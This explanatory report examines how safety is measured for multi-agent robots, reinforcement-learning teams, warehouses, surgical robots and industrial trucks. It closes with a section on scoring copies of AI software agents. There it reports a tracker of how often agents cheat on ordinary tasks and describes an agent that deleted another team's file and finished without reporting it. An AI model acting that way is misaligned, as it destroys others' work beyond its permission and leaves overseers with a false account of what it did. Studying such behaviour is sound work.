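Sometimes every agent keeps moving and obeys its rules, and the group still causes harm that none of the rules cover. Suppose no robot in a warehouse may block more than a quarter of the exit. Four robots can each obey that rule and together block the whole exit. Even checking every pair of robots wouldn't reveal the problem, since two robots can block only half of it.

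The same problem arises with congestion. At 20 metres per second with 29-metre gaps, a lane of 5-metre cars carries about 2,100 cars an hour. With the 54-metre gaps that guard against an instant stop ahead, it would carry about 1,200. Each car would be less likely to hit the one in front, but the queues could delay ambulances or push traffic onto more dangerous streets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this and reject rules so defensive that they block traffic. But the proof that no cars collide doesn't limit congestion, which needs a separate check.

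### Contracts between agents

One reply is to use assume-guarantee contracts, which specify what each agent guarantees and what assumptions about its surroundings that guarantee depends on. For example, the rear car could be guaranteed not to hit the car ahead if that car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared and doesn't reverse. To show that a group is safe, an engineer checks that the other agents' guarantees, or known facts about the surroundings, satisfy every assumption. The engineer then checks that the guarantees together imply the safety of the group.

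These arguments can become circular, because robot A may meet its guarantee only if robot B does, and B only if A does. The usual solution, which the RSS proof also uses, is to argue forward in time. If every agent has met its guarantee so far, each agent's contract ensures that it also does so for the next moment, and so on.

In the warehouse, the engineer would find that the robots' guarantees, even combined, don't ensure that the exit stays open, but only if someone had thought to make an open exit a requirement. Contracts also can't force a human driver to comply, though they let engineers check during operation whether the assumptions still hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes monitors, derived from a formal model, that measure how well a simulation agrees with that model.

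Contracts between different companies' cars need common assumptions. In 2022, the engineering standards body IEEE published a standard that defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users behave. According to IEEE (2026), an amendment published in May 2026 covers more situations and types of road user, and the working group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. A companion guide from April 2025 explains how to apply the standard, but IEEE cautions that following the guide does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. RSS is also still used for single cars. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it from one vehicle's point of view, because that vehicle doesn't control the others.

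### Joint limits and group requirements

Another approach is to limit the group directly. The warehouse could require that all the robots together block no more than 2 metres of the exit. Dividing this equally among 100 robots would give each one 2 centimetres, too little for any of them to leave. The robots would instead have to claim space as they reached the exit and release it afterwards, much as Parimi and Williams' agents share a risk budget. Unlike a fixed rule for each robot, this requires communication and a plan for when it fails.

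To avoid deadlock, the group must make progress as well as stay safe. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) prevents deadlock by making small changes to the robots' speeds. Suppose two robots are each 4 metres from the point where their paths cross, both moving at 1 metre per second, and one must be a metre past that point before the other arrives. If one speeds up by 25%, it covers 5 metres in the 4 seconds the other takes to get there, and neither has to stop.

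*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (November 2026) makes avoiding deadlock a formal requirement alongside safety. It defines deadlock as a state in which every robot is at rest, the controller commands none of them to move, and no robot has cleared the area of conflict. The controller also minimises an objective that includes a term for which robot in each pair should yield, so that identical robots don't both wait.

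This approach is easiest when one operator controls all the robots. If two companies' robots share a building, the companies need compatible rules for giving way, and neither can guarantee on its own that the robots won't get stuck.

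## What happens in multi-agent reinforcement learning when the safety limit changes form?

Robots can also learn to keep out of each other's way without an engineer writing the rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward when they help with its task, and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in the same simulator.

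The usual way to add safety is a constrained Markov game. At each step, every agent acts, the world changes, and the team receives a shared reward. Each agent may also receive a cost, such as 1 for touching another robot. The agents try to earn as much reward as possible while keeping their costs within a limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), the limit usually applies to the expected total cost over a run, but it can also apply at every step.

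### Four robots and five limits

Suppose four warehouse robots each receive a cost of 1 for every second they spend too close to something. In one run their costs are 1, 1, 1 and 37. The total of 40 meets a team budget of 40, but the fourth robot's cost far exceeds a per-robot limit of 10.

It also matters whether the same robot has the high cost in every run. In the table, Cᵢ is robot i's total cost in a run. The third column is for the case where the fourth robot always has the cost of 37, and the last column is for the case where a randomly chosen robot has it in each run.

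| Limit | In notation | Always the same robot | A random robot each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's expected total, at most 40 | E[C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄] ≤ 40 | Pass (40) | Pass (40) |
| Each robot's expected cost, at most 10 | E[Cᵢ] ≤ 10 for every i | Fail (37) | Pass (10) |
| Expected highest cost in a run, at most 10 | E[max over i of Cᵢ] ≤ 10 | Fail (37) | Fail (37) |
| Each robot's tail average over its worst 10% of runs, at most 10 | T(Cᵢ) ≤ 10 for every i | Fail (37) | Fail (37) |
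| No cost at any step | cost of i at step t = 0 for every i and t | Fail | Fail |

If each robot is equally likely to be the one in danger for 37 seconds, each has an expected cost of (37 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 10. All the robots then meet the limit of 10, although every run leaves one of them in danger for 37 seconds. This pattern is more likely when all the robots run the same policy and start in random places. In that case, a limit of 10 on each robot's expected cost is no stricter than a team budget of 40.

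The tail average detects both patterns here because it applies to each robot separately. The team's total is 40 in every run, so the tail average of that total is also 40, which would meet the team budget.

### What an expected cost can hide

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) put a limit on each agent's expected cost and introduced two algorithms that later papers still use for comparison. The first, MACPO, updates the agents one after another in small steps, each chosen to raise the team's reward while keeping the agent within its limit. The second, MAPPO-Lagrangian, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. Gu and colleagues proved that an idealised procedure keeps every agent within its limits after every update, but the working algorithms only approximate that procedure.

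The paper argues that agents should learn together because actions that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. For example, two cars might both cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. In another example, a car runs a red light and disrupts the traffic, which endangers pedestrians later. In the paper's game, an agent's immediate cost depends on its own action, so the other cars could incur the later costs. A limit for each car would then count those costs against the other cars instead of the car that ran the light.

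Even for a single agent, an expected cost can be a poor measure of safety. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, examine the common practice of using the safety condition itself as the cost. For instance, if two robots must stay 1 metre apart, the cost could be 1 minus their distance in metres, which is negative when they are safe. If they spend nine seconds 1.5 metres apart and one second touching, their average cost is (9 × −0.5 + 1) / 10 = −0.35. This meets a limit of zero because the safe seconds cancel out the collision.

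Tabas and colleagues suggest two simple changes to the cost. The first sets it to 1 whenever the robots are too close and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of time in violation, which is 10% here. The second sets it to the distance by which they are too close, or 0 if they are far enough apart, so a limit on the average also limits the tail average. That tail covers the worst moments, not the worst runs. By contrast, *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the tail average to a whole sequence of costs.

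Most of these algorithms also discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision after 100 steps counts 37% as much as one at the start, and one after 500 steps counts less than 1% as much. A policy could therefore meet its limit and still become dangerous late in a long shift.

### Limits for each agent, results for the team

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) tests a method called SS-MARL with a safety limit for each agent. Each simulated agent has to reach its own goal without hitting the others or any obstacle. The limit is one expected collision per agent in a run of 100 steps.

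The published costs appear to be team totals, since Du and colleagues say that SS-MARL meets its limit with nine agents at a cost of 7.00. The table gives those costs, with the average per agent in brackets. InforMARL, one of the methods they compare with SS-MARL, penalises collisions through the reward and sets no limit.

| | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL, one shared policy | 2.06 (0.69) | 4.11 (0.69) | 7.00 (0.78) |
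| SS-MARL, separate policies | 3.90 (1.30) | 6.49 (1.08) | 8.50 (0.94) |
| InforMARL | 3.93 (1.31) | 11.65 (1.94) | 14.03 (1.56) |
| MACPO, one shared policy | 7.72 (2.57) | 23.52 (3.92) | 38.20 (4.24) |

With a shared policy and random starting points, the agents are interchangeable, so the average is a fair estimate of each one's expected cost. In that case, SS-MARL meets its limit at all three sizes. With separate policies, the averages of 1.30 and 1.08 mean that at least one agent exceeded its limit. The average of 0.94 for nine agents is inconclusive, because one agent could have a cost of 5 while the others stayed near 0.4. Du and colleagues don't report each agent's cost, so we can't tell whether ranking the methods by their worst agent would change the order.

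The "success rate" in this study is the share of runs in which all the agents reach their goals, whether or not they collide on the way. The methods rank differently by success rate than by cost. With three agents, RMAPPO, which has a collision penalty but no limit, had the highest cost (10.42) and a success rate of 96%. MACPO with a shared policy had fewer collisions but a success rate of only 87%.

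A limit can also act as a target. Du and colleagues trained two agents with a limit of 1 collision each and then with a limit of 6. In both cases, the average number of collisions during training settled near the limit. The looser limit produced shorter but riskier routes. We should expect this whenever slightly more danger increases the reward, so a designer shouldn't set the limit at a level that would be barely tolerable in practice.

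They also tested a policy trained with three agents on teams of up to 96, in runs of 200 steps. Collisions stayed below five per agent, which was better than the alternatives they tested. But this doesn't show that the agents still met the original limit, and five collisions per agent would add up to 480 for a team of 96.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe a limit for each agent but report the team's total cost. Their results for a six-agent task with simulated robot hands allow a partial check of the per-agent limit. Costs can't be negative, so the worst agent's average cost must be between one sixth of the total and the full total.

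| | Team's average cost per run | Possible range for the worst agent |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC (limits each agent's tail average) | 7.2 | 1.2 to 7.2 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 26.9 | 4.5 to 26.9 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 11.0 to 66.1 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian is the safest by both measures, and WCMASAC is safer than MACPO by both. But HASAC-Lagrangian's worst agent could be safer than WCMASAC's or more dangerous than MACPO's. Zhu and colleagues also found that an attacker who slightly altered what a few agents observed could raise the team's cost without lowering its reward, so monitoring only task performance could miss the danger.

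### Dividing a shared budget

Some unsafe events can't be attributed to any one agent. If three robots push a package into an obstacle, the package collides, not any one robot. The team can have a limit on such collisions, but each robot still needs to learn what to do differently. If all three receive the same penalty, the two that were pushing towards the goal may stop pushing, leaving the team stuck.

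*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides the penalty among the robots according to their influence. It calculates how sensitive the run's safety margin is to each robot's action at each step, and splits any new cost in proportion. If the package overlaps an obstacle by 6 centimetres and the three robots' sensitivities are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, their shares are 4, 1 and 1. The shares always add up to the team's cost, so the budget doesn't change.

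The split is more a training signal than a fair measure of blame. It uses only the size of each robot's influence, not its direction, so a robot pushing the package away from the obstacle could receive as large a share as one pushing towards it. Zheng and colleagues suggest accounting for direction in future work.

Their cost is also the worst violation in a run rather than the sum of all violations, so one overlap of 6 centimetres gives the same cost as ten of them. The budget limits the average of this cost over many runs, so many runs without violations can still offset a severe collision in one run.

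The method was tested on three tasks, with each policy trained six times from different random starts. In the first task, three agents pushed a package past one, two or three obstacles. The table gives the share of runs without contact, and the share in which the package also reached its goal. MAPPO is a standard algorithm with no safety limit.

| | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MAPPO | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
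| One obstacle: no contact | 82.0% | 33.4% | 10.4% | 9.1% |
| One obstacle: no contact and goal reached | 35.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Three obstacles: no contact | 17.4% | 21.2% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| Three obstacles: no contact and goal reached | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0% |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL is clearly better both at avoiding contact and at delivering the package without contact. With three, MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids contact more often, but SafeDiSTL still delivers the package without contact more often. The results follow a similar pattern in the second task, where four agents had to travel past obstacles without losing their communication links. MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the links in 56.6% of runs and SafeDiSTL in 54.7%, but SafeDiSTL had the highest share of runs that both kept the links and reached the destination (43.9%).

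These reversals are weak evidence about which algorithm is better. The gap in the communication task is only two percentage points, while the standard deviations across training runs were 8 to 11 points. Even SafeDiSTL's best result for the package, 35.6%, would be useless in a warehouse. The reversals do show why safety figures should be reported with a measure of useful work, since a team that hardly moves can avoid most collisions.

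The third task was controlling traffic into a city centre that could hold about 8,800 vehicles before it became too congested. The three methods with limits reduced overloading by similar amounts but differed in how many trips they let through. SafeDiSTL let through 71% as many trips as MAPPO, MACPO 48% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 43%.

All these safety figures describe the whole team, so they can't reveal a robot that often caused the contact.

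### A limit at every step

A designer who wants no collisions might set the limit on expected cost to zero. If costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means violations have zero probability. But a zero limit makes training unstable in algorithms like MAPPO-Lagrangian, which raise the penalty weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) when the average cost exceeds the limit and lower it when the average is below. The average can't be below zero, so the weight can never fall. Eventually it is so large that a single violation causes a huge change in the policy.

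Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, propose a different approach, called Def-MARL. A function hᵢ is positive when agent i is in danger, and the requirement is

hᵢ ≤ 0 for every agent i at every step.

This is the same as requiring the highest value over all agents and steps to be at most zero. The aim is to find the smallest z for which some policy satisfies

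max(h, J − z) ≤ 0,

where h is that highest value and J measures how badly the team does its task, for example through delay. The condition holds only if the team is always safe and J is no higher than z. During training, the agents learn a policy for randomly chosen values of z, making the left-hand side as small as they can. The search for the smallest z comes later, while the agents are operating, when each one looks for the lowest z at which it expects to stay safe. Because z is subtracted instead of multiplying anything, a large z doesn't cause huge changes in the policy.

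The learned policy still breaks the limit sometimes, because a neural network only estimates the future value of h. Zhang and colleagues compensate with a safety buffer. In a task with three agents, 93.4% of agents stayed safe without a buffer and 100% with the largest one, while the task cost J rose by about 25%. They state that the theoretical guarantee doesn't hold when training is imperfect, so although the algorithm is designed to keep the robots within the limit at every step, they aren't proven to stay there.

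### Two meanings of "safety rate"

*GCBF+* (2024) describes a method that learns both a barrier function and a policy that respects it, so an engineer doesn't have to choose the function. Training uses 8 agents, and the tests use up to 1,024. The paper defines the safety rate as the share of agents that never collide during a run, so if 15 out of 100 agents collide, the rate is 85%. It also reports a success rate above 98% for 1,024 agents among 128 obstacles, where success means that an agent both stays safe and reaches its goal.

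The share of agents that avoid collisions is the natural measure for a passenger or the owner of one robot, but it can be very misleading for the operator of the whole fleet. With 1,024 agents, a safety rate of 99% means that about ten agents collide in an average run. If the agents collided independently, the chance of a run with no collisions would be 0.99^1024, or about 3 in 100,000.

Agents don't collide independently, because a collision involves two of them. If the ten agents formed about five separate pairs, and the pairs collided independently, the chance of a run with no collisions would be about 0.6%. At the other extreme, all 1,024 agents might collide in one run out of 100 and none in the other 99. The safety rate would still be 99%, but 99% of runs would have no collisions. The safety rate alone therefore doesn't determine how often a run is free of collisions.

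Zhang and colleagues use the same definition in their simulations. They trained Def-MARL with 8 agents and tested it with up to 512 at the same density. The last two columns below give estimates of the chance of a clean run under two assumptions.

| Agents | Published safety rate | Average number of unsafe agents per run | Clean runs if agents fail independently | Clean runs if agents collide in separate pairs |
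|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 | 94% | 97% |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 60% | 77% |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 | 8% | 28% |

The safety rate barely changes as the team grows, which is good evidence that each agent's risk stays about the same. But under either assumption, most runs with 512 agents include a collision.

In one experiment with real drones, however, Zhang and colleagues define the safety rate as the share of runs in which every drone stays safe. Two drones had to keep a third in view without getting too close to it, and each method was tested in 16 runs. Def-MARL scored 100%, as did a conventional controller that planned for both drones together. A version of that controller in which each drone planned separately scored 43.75% (7 of 16 runs).

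Under the definition used in the simulations, that last score would be 43.75% only if both drones were unsafe in all nine of the other runs, and 72% if only one was unsafe each time. The drone results and the simulation results therefore measure different quantities. Sixteen clean runs are also weak evidence, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a 17% chance that any given run is unsafe.

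Neither paper gives the share of clean runs in its large simulations, so readers can't check whether the methods would rank differently by that measure. The ranking could easily change. Suppose each run has 1,000 agents. With one method, ten agents collide in every run, so its safety rate is 99%. With another, 200 agents collide in one run out of ten and none collide in the rest, so its safety rate is 98%. The first method has the better safety rate but no clean runs, while 90% of the second's runs are clean.

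The ranking does change when *GCBF+* measures how many agents reach their goals. In the tests without obstacles, its method was the safest in dense crowds, but fewer of its agents arrived as the crowd grew, probably because of deadlock. Nearly all the agents trained with InforMARL arrived, but many more of them collided.

### From simulated costs to real fleets

These studies use simplified definitions of harm. SS-MARL counts collisions, so it treats a light touch the same as a crash at full speed. In *GCBF+*, agents continue on their way after colliding, whereas a real crash could block an aisle and cause more collisions behind it. In the drone experiments, "unsafe" includes entering a safety zone wider than the drone itself, and the drones that broke this rule in one task didn't touch.

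The limits are design choices too. SS-MARL's limit of one collision per agent in 100 steps is useful for comparing algorithms, but if each step lasted a tenth of a second, it would allow a robot 360 collisions an hour. By comparison, Waymo's robotaxis have about one injury crash per 60,000 hours of driving if they average 25 mph.

Simulations could test for such rare events, but the published experiments are too small. *GCBF+* averages its results over 96 runs for each setting. If a shared fault made all the agents collide in 1% of runs, there would be a 38% chance that none of the 96 runs showed it. Having many agents in each run doesn't help, because they would all fail in the same runs.

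Zhang and colleagues also note that their method doesn't consider sensor noise, disturbances to the agents' movement or communication delays. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tested their method on real robots. A limit on the highest cost, or one that applies at every step, can only cover the conditions the designer put into the simulator.

The condition behind *GCBF+* also assumes that the other agents follow the policy used in training. A warehouse would break that assumption if it updated half its robots on Monday and the rest on Tuesday.

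## What do the records of warehouse, delivery and surgical robots show?

Real warehouses, unlike simulated ones, have people working in them, and the public records count injuries to those people instead of collisions between robots. American employers must send the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, yearly totals for each warehouse with at least 20 employees. An injury is recordable if it needs more than first aid, or keeps someone away from work or from their usual job. The standard rate is

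recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked,

because 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year. The rate describes a site and its workers, not its machines, so anyone interested in robots has to compare sites that use them with sites that don't.

### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, made people miss work, while non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no missed work. The data covered more than 140 warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries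 but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

The likely explanation is that robots do much of the lifting and walking, while the remaining workers repeat the same movements faster. In online posts the researchers analysed, workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some had to pick items two or three times as fast.

A single combined injury rate could have risen or fallen with robots, depending on the share of injuries that were severe. Suppose a traditional site has 100 injuries a year, half of them severe. With robots, the 50 severe injuries become 30 and the 50 non-severe ones become 88.5, so the total rises by 18.5%. If 80 of the 100 were severe, the total would fall by about 17%. The break-even point is about 66% severe. Across Amazon's warehouses and delivery sites in 2020, only 40% of recordable injuries involved missed work, so a combined rate would probably have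 made robots look harmful. Whether they were harmful depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a non-severe one. In the first example, robots prevent 20 severe injuries and add 38.5 non-severe ones, which is an improvement if a severe injury is more than about twice as bad.

Other comparisons of Amazon's sites disagree even on whether injury rates are higher or lower at robotic warehouses. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) describes an analysis of internal records by Reveal, an investigative news organisation. OnLabor cites a union coalition's figures for 2019, and Amazon gave GeekWire its own figures for 2022.

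| Comparison by | Years | Injuries counted | Rate at robotic sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Four years to 2019 | Injuries in internal records | 50% higher |
| Union coalition | 2019 | Missed work or lighter duties | 54% higher |
| Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran | 2016–2020 | Missed work | 40% lower |
| Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran | 2016–2020 | No missed work | 77% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable | 15% lower |
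| Amazon | 2022 | Missed work | 18% lower |

Different definitions explain only part of this. If all recordable injuries were 15% lower in 2022 and those that caused missed work were 18% lower, the remaining injuries must have been lower too, unless they were less than a sixth of the total. That decrease is the opposite of the 77% increase. Amazon may have improved its robotic sites after 2020, or the sites may have differed in age, staffing or the weight of the goods they handled. Amazon didn't tell GeekWire how many sites it compared or give figures for earlier years, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

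### Missed work and lighter duties

The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) analyses the data that Amazon sent to OSHA. The Center is a coalition of unions and a critic of the company, but it publishes its counts, which give these rates per 100 full-time workers:

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All recordable injuries | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Lost-time injuries (missed work) | 2.6 | 1.2 |
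| Light-duty injuries (restricted or different work) | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable injuries | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Days away from work | 122 | 32 |
| Days of restricted or different work | 215 | 260 |

The lost-time rate fell by more than half, the light-duty rate rose by about a third, and the total fell by 9%. Injuries may have become milder. Amazon may also have found light work for injured people who would previously have stayed at home, which would lower the lost-time rate even if injuries were just as bad. The same problem affects the comparison of robotic and traditional sites, because a "severe" injury there is also one that caused someone to miss work.

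The Center adds lost-time and light-duty injuries together and calls the total serious injuries. Amazon objects that this is not a regulatory measure and prefers the recordable and lost-time rates, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2023). In 2024, Amazon's warehouses had fewer lost-time injuries than other companies' warehouses (about 1.0 per 100 workers, compared with at least 1.3) but more serious injuries by the Center's definition (5.9 per 100, compared with 3.0). An injury that limits someone's work for weeks isn't trivial, so reports should give the light-duty rate alongside the lost-time rate.

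Amazon's 2025 figures suggest the pattern may be changing. In its American warehouses, the recordable rate fell by 16% in a year while the lost-time rate stayed flat, so the improvement must have come from injuries that caused no lost time. Amazon gives no separate figures for robotic sites.

### The choice of benchmark

In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee accused Amazon of choosing flattering comparisons. Their report, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), gives a rate of 6.54 recordable injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2023. That is 21% above the average for American warehouses with at least 1,000 employees (5.4) and 36% above the average for all warehouses (4.8). It is about 75% above the Strategic Organizing Center's figure for warehouses that Amazon doesn't run (3.7).

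Amazon used the first benchmark. The committee objects that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses had more than 1,000 employees. Amazon replies that the buildings in the comparison have 1,400 employees on average. These figures can both be correct, because a few very large sites raise the average. The committee's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amazon employed nearly 80% of the people who worked in warehouses of that size, so it was comparing itself largely with its own warehouses.

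The measured change also depends on the starting year. Amazon's warehouse rate fell by 27% between 2019 and 2023, from 9.01 to 6.54, but the 2023 rate was less than 1% below the 2020 rate of 6.59. Neither 2019 nor 2020 is a good baseline. The 2019 rate was 24% higher than the 2017 rate, and in 2020 Amazon relaxed some of its speed requirements because of the pandemic.

An internal Amazon study called Project Soteria found that injury risk fell when the company gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining them for being too slow, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Amazon's leaders refused to make the changes permanent. The company says its economists found the study flawed, and that a judge in Washington state ruled that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous.

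Amazon also argues that its deliveries have become faster while its injury rates have fallen. This is weak evidence about the pace of work, because the company attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, which can shorten delivery times without anyone picking items faster.

Injury rates also vary widely around the company's average. One warehouse in Spokane had 27 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, and the ten worst sites all had more than 17. Unlike a single robotaxi, a large warehouse has enough injuries in one year for us to judge its safety fairly. At Amazon's average rate, a site with 1,000 full-time workers would average 65 injuries a year, and the count would usually fall between about 50 and 81. At Spokane's rate, the same site would have 270, far outside that range. At a site with 20 workers, five injuries would give a rate of 25 per 100 but might just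 be bad luck.

### Injuries per hour, per item and per robot

If robots let each worker pick twice as many items an hour, a 77% rise in non-severe injuries per hour is an 11% fall in those injuries per item. As with the coal mines, the hourly rate matters to workers and the per-item rate matters to anyone planning output.

Injury counts can also mislead when they aren't adjusted for hours worked. The Strategic Organizing Center found 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Amazon's 2024 Prime Day sale, about a third more than in the week before. If employees also worked a third more hours, the risk per hour didn't change. But the Center says internal documents obtained by the Senate committee show that weekly injury rates were highest during such sales, so more hours probably don't explain the whole increase.

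None of these rates measures how safe a robot is. Amazon had more than 750,000 mobile robots by 2023, but dividing its injuries by that number would be meaningless, because more than half of those injuries are strains and sprains. The OSHA totals don't include the number of injuries that robots directly caused or the hours the robots ran near people, and a useful rate would need both.

Occasionally an investigation traces harm to one machine. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of how companies disclose AI incidents, includes the case but does not identify the machine's maker. It found no mention of AI harm in Amazon's annual reports before or after the incident. At a site with 3,000 full-time workers, 24 recordable injuries would raise the yearly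 injury rate by 0.8 per 100 workers, whether they came from one incident like this or from 24 separate sprains.

### Surgical robots

Surgical robots have a better denominator, the number of operations. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used software to analyse reports from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of medical device problems. It found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions, over an estimated 1.75 million operations. A later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still treats this as the most comprehensive analysis.

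From 2007 onwards, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations. The analysis found 106 adverse events per 100,000 operations in gynaecology and urology, which used robots most, and 233 in heart, chest, head and neck surgery. Both figures are above 83, probably because they also count operations that surgeons had to finish by another method.

The overall average therefore depends on the mix of operations, just as a robotaxi fleet's average depends on its mix of cities. At these rates, a hospital with 90% of its robotic operations in the first group would have 119 events per 100,000, and one with an equal split would have 170.

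Heart operations may be riskier by any method, and the analysis gives no matching rate for surgery without robots, so the gap doesn't show that robots are less suitable for them. MAUDE also contains only the problems that someone reports, so the true rates could be equal if surgeons in the second group reported such events 2.2 times as often. Similarly, safety could have improved since 2007 despite a stable reported rate if reporting became more complete.

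The rate also describes the whole operation, including the patient, the surgeon and the instruments as well as the robot. In 14.7% of the reports, pieces of burnt or broken instruments fell into the patient, while 5.0% involved system or software errors. In gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020, most instrument malfunctions likewise involved accessories rather than the robot.

Reported injuries are too rare to identify a single bad robot. At the average rate, a surgical robot used for 300 operations a year would have one reported injury or death about every four years. It would have about 1.4 reported malfunctions a year, so malfunctions are more useful for identifying a bad robot, provided that staff report them consistently.

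### Delivery robots

No well-known public record gives injuries per distance travelled for pavement delivery robots, so we have no usable rate to compare with those for robotaxis or surgical robots. The total number of deliveries can't replace distance, because trips differ in length.

Even the distance driven would be an incomplete measure of risk on pavements, because a kilometre outside a school at three in the afternoon involves more people than a kilometre on an empty street at night. A robot that stops on a narrow pavement can also force a wheelchair user into the road without touching anyone. To measure these risks, a city would need reports of blocked pavements as well as injuries, and the distance driven in each district.

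### Reliability standards for each machine

Manufacturers can't wait for injury records before they sell a machine, so safety standards limit how often its protective functions may fail. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, assigns a required performance level to each safety function, such as detecting a person in the truck's path. A general machinery standard, ISO 13849-1, defines these levels by the average chance per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone. The levels also depend on design features such as backup channels and the ability to detect faults.

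A fleet of 1,000 machines running all year accumulates 1,000 × 8,760 = 8.76 million hours. Multiplying by the hourly limits gives the number of dangerous failures to expect in one safety function:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per machine-hour | Expected failures a year in 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 9 to 26 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0.9 to 9 |
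| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.09 to 0.9 |

ISO 3691-4 requires performance level d for detecting people. At the least reliable end of that level, one truck has less than a 1% chance of losing this function in a year, but a fleet of 1,000 would have almost nine such failures on average, and 750,000 trucks would have about 6,600. The required level stays the same however many trucks the operator buys, whereas the aviation guidelines limit the total for the fleet as well as the risk to each passenger.

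A dangerous failure can injure someone only if a person gets in the truck's way before anyone notices the fault. Suppose each truck needs to stop for a person once every 100 hours on average, and a daily test reveals any failure. In about 11% of failures, someone would get in the way before the test, so the 1,000 trucks would fail to stop for a person about once a year. With a weekly test, this would happen between four and five times a year.

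An operator with a large fleet can at least check the manufacturer's figure for the failure rate. By the rule of three, it takes three million hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million per hour. One truck would take more than 340 years to reach that total, but 1,000 trucks would take about four months, as long as the operator tests the function often enough to notice failures.

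The hourly rate covers only random hardware failures. For software errors, ISO 13849-1 sets requirements for development and testing but gives no rate. It also requires protection against common causes of failure inside one machine, such as a voltage surge that destroys both channels of a sensor, but it includes no calculation of the chance that many machines fail together. If a faulty update stopped all 1,000 trucks from detecting people, their calculated hardware failure rate would still be below one in a million per hour.

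## How should many copies of an AI software agent be scored?

Copies of an AI software agent have no brakes or sensors to wear out, so only the tasks, the tools and chance make their runs differ. Testers therefore usually score the model instead of each copy. They give it a set of tasks, mark each run as safe or unsafe, and report

unsafe-run rate = unsafe runs / all runs.

When a test has several scenarios, testers often calculate the rate for each and then average them. This gives every scenario the same weight, no matter how often it comes up in real work.

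### An average over 25 scenarios

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

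A model's cheating rate in its worst scenario must be between its average rate and 25 times that average. It reaches the upper limit only if all the cheating happened in one scenario.

| | Average cheating rate | Possible rate in the worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.8% to 20% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 1.1% to 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4.1% to 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8.0% to 100% |
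| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 50.9% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 62.8% to 100% |

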